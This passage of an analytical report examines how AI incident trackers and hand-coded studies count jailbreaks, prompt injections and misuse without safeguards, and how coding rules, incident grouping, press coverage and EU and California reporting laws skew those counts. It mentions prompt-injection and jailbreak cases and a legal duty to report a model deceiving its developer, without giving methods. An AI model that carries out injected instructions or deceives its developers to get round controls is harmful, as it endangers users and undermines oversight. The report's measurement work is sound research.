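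Relabelling may have contributed to the rise in domain 4 as well. The five largest domains grew by 159 incidents in total, and domain 4 accounts for 126 of these (79%), well above the 57% the tracker found for 2025. Either the added incidents included an unusually high share of misuse, or the software moved some older incidents into domain 4.

AIID's page also leaves out many incidents. It covers 988, while the MIT tracker now covers 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. AIID showed the same counts for the largest subdomains in August 2026 as in July, which suggests that it updates the labels in batches. Incident 1238 has labels, so the missing incidents aren't all those after number 988. But if most of them are recent, AIID's page understates the share of fraud.

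#### Differences between AIID and the MIT tracker

Differences in coverage explain much of the gap between AIID and the MIT tracker. The tracker's overview includes roughly 230 more incidents than AIID's July page, with 143 more in domain 4, nearly all of them fraud. But the two list about the same number of system failures (domain 7). It would be surprising if the additional incidents included hardly any system failures, so the two sources probably also label some of the same incidents differently. Comparing them record by record would show whether they do.

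Even close agreement between the two sets of labels would be weak evidence that they are right. AIID credits its MIT labels to Simon Mylius's work, and he also developed the early version of the tracker. The two sets of software therefore share an origin and may make the same mistakes.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's figures suggest that changes in software can alter the results. Its overview puts 35% of incidents, about 426, in the "High Risk" class of the EU's AI Act. The current tracker gives 26%, or about 416 if this covers all 1,600 incidents. The number in this class hadn't risen even though the database had grown by nearly 400 incidents. In the June pilot, the team rewrote its instructions for this set of labels because several models had applied them badly, and it planned to reclassify the whole database. The new instructions could plausibly explain the lower share, though the tracker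 gives no cause.

The planned reclassification will probably change the domain counts too. If the tracker keeps the old labels and records which model and instructions produced each set, readers can distinguish real changes in AI incidents from changes in the classification software. But domain 4 still won't show whether jailbreaks have become more common, because it would include both jailbreaks and misuse without safeguards.

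## How the choice of codes changes incident counts

The trackers' own labels don't show how common jailbreaks are. Li and colleagues came closer to measuring this by reading incidents and recording by hand how each one came about. They counted 198 incidents of malicious use and only 19 in which adversarial prompting succeeded. Their labels don't support the conclusion that people who misuse generative AI rarely need a jailbreak.

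### A hand-coded set of 499 incidents

*Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li and Bickersteth, 2025) uses incidents from two trackers, AIID and AIAAIC, in which a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. Li and Bickersteth removed duplicates, so an event that both trackers cover counts once. This left 499 incidents.

Two of the researchers coded the incidents. They practised on a random tenth, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. They entered up to two harms per incident, but as many failure modes as applied. Each incident ended up with a single set of labels, which don't show how often the coders initially disagreed, and the paper doesn't report that figure.

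If a news report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that she suffered for it. Coders who applied this rule to a demonstration of a jailbroken chatbot could record a harm that never happened, because the worst case is that somebody acts on the chatbot's answer.

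Three of the 14 failure modes bear on jailbreaks, prompt injection and unguarded misuse.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | A bad actor uses generative AI to help harm others | 198 | 39.7% |
| Lack of robustness against adversarial prompting | A system misbehaves because of adversarial prompting | 19 | 3.8% |
| Failure of safety guardrails | A safety feature fails or causes a new problem | 13 | 2.6% |

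Each of these labels covers more than one mechanism. "Adversarial prompting" fits both the thief who jailbreaks a chatbot and the thief who emails instructions to the letting agency's assistant. "Malicious use" fits both the chatbot case and the laptop case, so it doesn't separate misuse of a model with safeguards from misuse of one without. A guardrail can fail because of a jailbreak or because it misses a harmful request made without any trick. The definition also covers a safety feature that works but causes other problems.

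One example in the slides shows that the single code "malicious use" can cover different kinds of misuse. Two men in China used an app from the black market to turn photographs into videos of moving faces. With the videos, they fooled the tax authority's face-recognition check and then issued fake invoices, a fraud of about 500 million yuan ($76 million). Li and Bickersteth give this incident one failure mode, malicious use, although it involved two systems. The app apparently did what its buyers wanted without any safeguard in the way, but the face check was itself a safeguard, which the men defeated.

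### Why the shares can't be added

The shares of incidents labeled malicious use, adversarial prompting and guardrail failure add up to 46.1%. The share with at least one of these labels is lower if any incident has more than one, and an incident in which someone jailbreaks a chatbot to commit fraud could reasonably have all three. If every incident of adversarial prompting or guardrail failure also involved malicious use, the combined share would be 39.7%, the same as for malicious use alone.

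The published totals narrow the possible overlap:

1. Adversarial prompting and guardrail failure belong to a group of five failure modes that arise in development and evaluation. The counts for those five add up to 126, but the team gives the group's total as 118.
2. If the group total counts each incident once, the extra eight labels come from incidents with more than one label in the group.
3. At most eight incidents can therefore have both labels, so between 24 and 32 incidents have at least one of them. That is 4.8% to 6.4% of the 499.
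4. Between 166 and 198 incidents of malicious use have neither label.

The paper's public dataset lists labels for each incident, so anyone who needs the exact overlap can count it instead of using these ranges.

At least 84% of the malicious-use incidents have no label for a safeguard that failed or a prompt that defeated one. Most of the incidents that combine malicious use with the most common harms involve deepfakes, such as a cloned voice used to trick a company into paying a fraudster. News reports of such cases seldom reveal how the deepfake was produced, so the 84% figure doesn't measure how much misuse happened without safeguards.

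Coders could give an incident more than one label, but they entered only 557 labels for 499 incidents across all 14 failure modes. If every incident has at least one label, at most 58 have two or more. Li and Bickersteth give the example of a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They coded the incident as hallucination and also as improper use, since the lawyer had failed to check the cases. Allowing several labels won't help coders record the jailbreak behind a scam, because the jailbreak, unlike the facts of the lawyer's case, seldom becomes public.

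#### The finding on open-source models

Whenever Li and colleagues knew which tool had made fake nude images, it relied on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, a pattern that bears directly on missing safeguards. They conjecture that the same is true of most of the worst applications, but acknowledge that public reports seldom show whether a model was open or closed.

The finding is unsurprising, but it is weaker as evidence about the tools that nobody identified. The owner of a nudify website that ran on a commercial company's model would have good reason to hide this, because the company could cut off access. A tool built on an open-source model may also have had safeguards, since its operator may have added a filter that a customer then got around. Such a filter seems unlikely on a nudify service, but it would be a mistake to assume that the tools in the rest of the 198 incidents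 had none.

### Ten invented incidents

Counting rules can change the result even when everybody agrees on the facts. Suppose a tracker's editors receive ten reports:

- two jailbreaks that led to harm
- two jailbreak demonstrations, with no victims
- one prompt injection that led to harm
- one harmful prompt injection whose planted text also jailbroke the model (the mixed case)
- three harmful unguarded misuses
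- one harmful, deliberate misuse of a system that may or may not have had a safeguard (the unclear case).

The editors want to publish the percentage of incidents that were jailbreaks. The table gives this percentage under five rules. The last column shows the percentage if the unclear case later turns out to be a jailbreak.

| Rule | Incidents counted | Incidents with the label | Share | Share if the unclear case was a jailbreak |
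|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only; mixed case coded as injection | 8 | 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Harm only; mixed case gets both labels | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Demonstrations included; mixed case coded as injection | 10 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| Demonstrations included; mixed case gets both labels | 10 | 5 | 50% | 60% |
| Demonstrations included; one "adversarial" label for jailbreaks and injections | 10 | 6 | 60% | 70% |

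All of these figures are correct. A newspaper could cite the same ten reports to say that jailbreaks cause a quarter of AI incidents or that adversarial attacks account for 60% of them. The 60% comes from a merged category like the one Cisco adopted, so it isn't a figure for jailbreaks. A reader comparing two trackers could easily miss that.

Including demonstrations doubles the number of jailbreaks from two to four but raises the total only from eight to ten, because both demonstrations in this set are jailbreaks. Demonstrations in real trackers are probably also mostly jailbreaks, since researchers and security companies publish the jailbreaks they find but don't need to demonstrate that a model without refusals will answer a plain request.

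#### The unclear case

Under the harm-only rule, jailbreaks make up between 25% and 37.5% of incidents, and unguarded misuse makes up between 37.5% and 50%. The two can't both be at the top of their ranges, because the unclear case can only be one of them.

Editors can avoid the range by coding the case as unguarded because the report doesn't mention a jailbreak, but this treats missing evidence as evidence that there was no jailbreak. Leaving the case out also avoids the range, but it raises the jailbreak share to two in seven, or 29%. That figure is a fair estimate only if unclear cases divide between the mechanisms in the same way as clear ones. They probably don't, because a jailbreak is harder to see from outside than a website that openly sells fake nudes.

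A range of 12.5 percentage points would be narrow for a real tracker. In 48 of 200 incidents (24%), Hoffmann couldn't determine whether someone had built a tool for harm or misused an ordinary one. If the mechanism were unknown in the same proportion of incidents, the range for jailbreaks would be 24 percentage points wide.

### Dividing by incidents or by labels

If the mixed case gets two labels, the eight harmful incidents have nine labels in total. Three of the incidents have a jailbreak label, which is 37.5% of incidents but only 33% of labels. Both percentages are valid, but only the first shows how often a jailbreak was involved. The shares of incidents for all the labels will add up to more than 100%, which is correct because multi-label coding counts the mixed case under both of its labels.

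The choice of denominator can be confusing. For example, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,705 news articles from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Its labels describe what people did after an incident, such as withdrawing a product or suing its maker, not the mechanism of the incident. A language model found such responses in 6,893 articles and gave each of these up to five labels, for a total of 23,994 labels.

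The team started with a published list of 23 kinds of response and added nine. The new kinds received 9,629 labels and the old ones 14,365. The paper calls this a 67% expansion of the list, but that figure is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones. The list itself grew by 39%, from 23 entries to 32, and the new kinds account for 40% of all labels. These figures don't give the share of articles that described a new kind of response, because one article can have several labels.

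The articles averaged 3.5 labels each, compared with 1.1 failure modes per incident in the hand-coded set. Part of the gap must come from what the labels describe, since a company can easily apologise, remove a feature and face a lawsuit after the same incident. The instructions to coders also matter. Two trackers that both allow several labels may use them so differently that their percentages aren't comparable.

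### How many events make one incident

Editors have to decide where an incident starts and ends before they can label it. Atherton and McGregor define an AIID record as covering a specific harmful or near-harmful event "or traceable episode", and an episode can be very large.

Paeth and colleagues use Russian disinformation to illustrate the difficulty of counting incidents. A deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, has its own record because journalists reported on it in enough detail. An influence campaign across Latin America also has one record, though it contained many separate acts, so each case adds one to the total. The editors can't always record events separately, because journalists often merge them into a larger story and leave out the details needed to tell them apart.

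The same problem arises when a system fails many people in the same way. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. AIID records the scandal as one incident, but an editor could argue that each family's case was a separate incident. Some car crashes have their own records, while another record covers a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

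The way editors group incidents can change the share of jailbreaks even when the number of jailbreaks stays the same. Suppose pupils at one school committed the three unguarded misuses in the invented set, all with the same nudify app. If the editors combine them into one record, the eight harmful incidents become six, and the share of jailbreaks rises from 25% to 33%. Suppose instead that one of the three misuses involved 13 customers of an app, and the editors give each customer a separate record. The total rises to 20, and the share of jailbreaks falls to 10%.

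In real data, grouping many events into one incident probably lowers the count of misuse without safeguards more than the count of jailbreaks. Thousands of people can misuse a tool in the same way when it takes no skill, and a tracker may record them all as one incident, as with the sexualised images made with Grok. Elaborate attacks are more likely to get their own records. There are exceptions, such as Incident 420, which covers many ChatGPT users.

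AIID has proposed a compromise called a variant, which Atherton and McGregor define as a distinct incident that involves the same systems as a known one, with substantially similar causes and harms. A tracker that links variants to a main record can publish two totals, one for kinds of event and one for occurrences. To count mechanisms this way, editors must check that the causes are similar. Two pupils may use the same image generator to make the same kind of picture, but one may ask plainly while the other rewords a refused request.

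### Articles, flaws and attacks

Article counts are easy to mistake for incident counts. According to McGregor, AIID had 6,173 reports in May 2026, but these describe only about 1,600 incidents, an average of about four reports each. Popchanovska and colleagues also count articles, and they don't describe merging those about the same event. An incident that appears in all three of their sources, or that many newspapers cover, therefore adds more to their totals.

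Counting articles instead of incidents would matter a great deal for jailbreaks. Suppose that nine of the ten invented incidents get one article each, and that the tenth, a jailbreak demonstration, gets 11, the number of reports attached to Incident 420. Jailbreaks would then make up 40% of incidents but 70% of articles (14 of 20), because one demonstration got more coverage.

Security databases use other units. A list of flaws would count EchoLeak once, even though no theft is known, while a list of attacks would omit it. The Cline case would count as one successful attack or about 4,000 downloads. If the four jailbreaks in the invented set all exploited the same gap in one chatbot's training, they would be four events but one flaw. A developer deciding what to repair needs the number of flaws, while someone studying how often people come to harm needs the number of incidents and preferably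 the number of victims too.

### What a tracker leaves out

A tracker's scope affects how many incidents it records for each mechanism, even before anyone applies a label. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a November 2025 study, covers safety incidents and rights violations. It excludes security incidents, in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it acknowledges that these can be related to the incidents it covers. That limit is reasonable for a study of institutional design, but a tracker that adopted it would leave out most prompt injections.

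The exclusion removes the injection and the mixed case from the eight harmful incidents in the invented set. Jailbreaks then make up two of the remaining six, or 33%. If the editors also follow McGregor's rule that misuse becomes a security matter when there is a guardrail, they have to remove the jailbreaks too. That leaves only the three unguarded misuses and the unclear case, so a reader of the tracker would think that nobody attacks AI systems.

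Paeth and colleagues say that annotators needn't apply the GMF taxonomy to incidents in which a system worked properly and someone used it to do harm. Counts based on the taxonomy will therefore include little misuse of systems that lack safeguards, however common it is.

The share of incidents that involve adversarial prompting also depends on which types of AI are counted. Text systems produced 219 of the 499 incidents in the hand-coded set, and the rest involved images, video, audio or a mixture. The 19 incidents of adversarial prompting are 3.8% of the whole set, but would be 8.7% of the text incidents if all 19 involved text. That is an upper limit, but including a large number of deepfakes can make attacks on chatbots look rare.

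Li and colleagues contrast their results with those of Velázquez and colleagues (2024), who studied 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most harms weren't malicious. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common failure mode, and they attribute the difference to generative AI. Generative AI probably explains some of the difference, since an image generator is more useful to a blackmailer than a program that sorts job applications. But the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because 301 of the 499 generative AI incidents don't have the malicious-use label, even though it is the most common one. Velázquez and colleagues also used language models to classify their incidents, so differences in coding may explain part of the gap.

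### What the law requires companies to report

In future, trackers could draw on reports that companies must file by law. The EU and California have both created such duties, but they define an incident much more narrowly than AIID does.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train |
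| What they must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights or after a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
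| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret the EU's rule. Its examples of high-risk systems include software that assesses medical images, credit applications and job candidates. An ordinary chatbot or email assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, a duty the draft doesn't cover.

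In the draft, the Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A model with no refusal training that writes a fraudulent email on request hasn't deviated from its normal performance, so unguarded misuse may not count as an incident. The draft also limits reporting to harm from a system's intended use or "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use. A provider could argue that a jailbreak was unexpected. Because jailbreaks are well known, this would be hard to defend for a common method, but it might succeed for a new one.

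The EU's rule could still produce better evidence about causes than news reports do. Providers must investigate a serious incident without delay and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. The European Commission gives changes to log files as an example of what to consider. When it published its draft guidance, the Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The EU has since amended the AI Act, so the date may have moved.

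California's threshold is higher still. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have played a particular part, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The 2025 espionage campaign probably wouldn't have met this definition, because human operators approved the main steps and there is no report of damage on that scale.

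The law does cover one kind of event even when no one is harmed. A developer must report when its model uses deception to subvert the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. This doesn't cover jailbreak demonstrations, because in those the user deceives the model.

Companies would not have to report any of the three thefts of €1,200 under either rule. California's figures also would not separate the mechanisms in more serious cases. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will see only anonymised totals. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the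 Business and Professions Code*. Even if it lists no incidents, any number of ordinary jailbreaks may have occurred.

A 2023 Chinese regulation, by contrast, requires companies that provide generative AI services to report illegal content to the government, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes. A count based on content could include a successful demonstration that Californian law would not cover, and it wouldn't matter whether the user had needed a jailbreak.

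### Press coverage

Coding choices and press bias both distort incident counts, but only coding choices can be reversed. If a tracker has combined jailbreaks with prompt injections, someone can separate them by rereading the records, but this won't recover incidents that no journalist covered.

Li and colleagues expect news reports to contain too many sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, and too few failures in the design of safeguards. Companies find many such failures during testing and usually have no duty or incentive to publish them. People who break rules on AI use at work or university also conceal it. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) also found that AI developers and users report too little. MIT cautions users of its tracker that the underlying reports are voluntary and vary in quality and detail.

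The bias probably affects each mechanism differently. It favours misuse because deepfakes make good stories, and demonstrations because security companies want publicity for their discoveries. A harmful prompt injection may receive no coverage if the letting agency never finds out why its assistant sent the notice, or finds out and keeps quiet.

Search terms add another bias. To check their pooled data, Popchanovska and colleagues searched for articles using the names of chatbots alongside words such as "hallucinations", "mistake" and "failure", and kept 50 of about 200 results. These words suit a search for systems that went wrong, but they would tend to miss stories about systems that did what a criminal asked.

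Aviation researchers can estimate how many incidents their records miss. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach US reporting systems. Several groups report these collisions separately. Air traffic staff, for example, supplied 7% of the reports in the main database and added details to another 7% that came from elsewhere. This overlap helps to show what any one source misses. AI trackers have less independent overlap because AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor all depend heavily on the same news coverage, so an event may appear in all three simply because a widely read newspaper covered it.

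### What a trend can show

A tracker's published count of jailbreaks is the number that happened, multiplied by the share that reached the tracker and by the share of those that coders identified as jailbreaks.

Suppose 1,000 harmful jailbreaks happen every year. In one year, 10% reach the tracker and coders identify 40% of those as jailbreaks, so the tracker lists 40. The next year, journalists take more interest and 15% reach the tracker. A new codebook also tells coders what evidence to look for, and they identify 80% of those. The tracker now lists 120 jailbreaks, three times as many as the year before, although the number that happened hasn't changed.

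Recoding the older incidents with the new codebook would remove one of these effects. The first year's count would rise to 80, and the apparent increase would shrink from 200% to 50%. The remaining increase comes entirely from press coverage, but no one could tell that from the records. Paeth and colleagues add that clearer definitions and examples reduce but don't eliminate differences between annotators, so a change of staff can also change the counts.

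Percentages are less sensitive than raw counts to changes in overall press coverage. If the press covers twice as many AI incidents of every kind, the counts double but the percentages stay the same. The percentages are still misleading if coverage of one mechanism grows faster than coverage of the others, as might happen after a famous jailbreak.

The counts are also small. If a second set of 499 incidents contained 27 cases of adversarial prompting instead of 19, the count would be 42% higher, but a difference of eight could easily be due to chance. A tracker would need a much larger change, or several years of figures, to draw conclusions from the size of the increase.

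Consistent classification doesn't remove these problems. When Popchanovska and colleagues tried different instructions for their language model, the percentage of labels in each category changed by only 1 to 3%. This suggests that the labelling was stable, but the articles may still not represent what happened in the world, and the categories may still not separate the things a reader wants to compare.

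A trend is most informative when a tracker publishes figures for all mechanisms together, including unknown cases. If the number of jailbreaks falls, safeguards may have improved, coders may have become more cautious and coded doubtful cases as "unknown", or offenders may have switched to models without safeguards. In the last case, unguarded misuse should rise as jailbreaks fall, and a tracker that counted only jailbreaks would report progress while the number of victims stayed the same.
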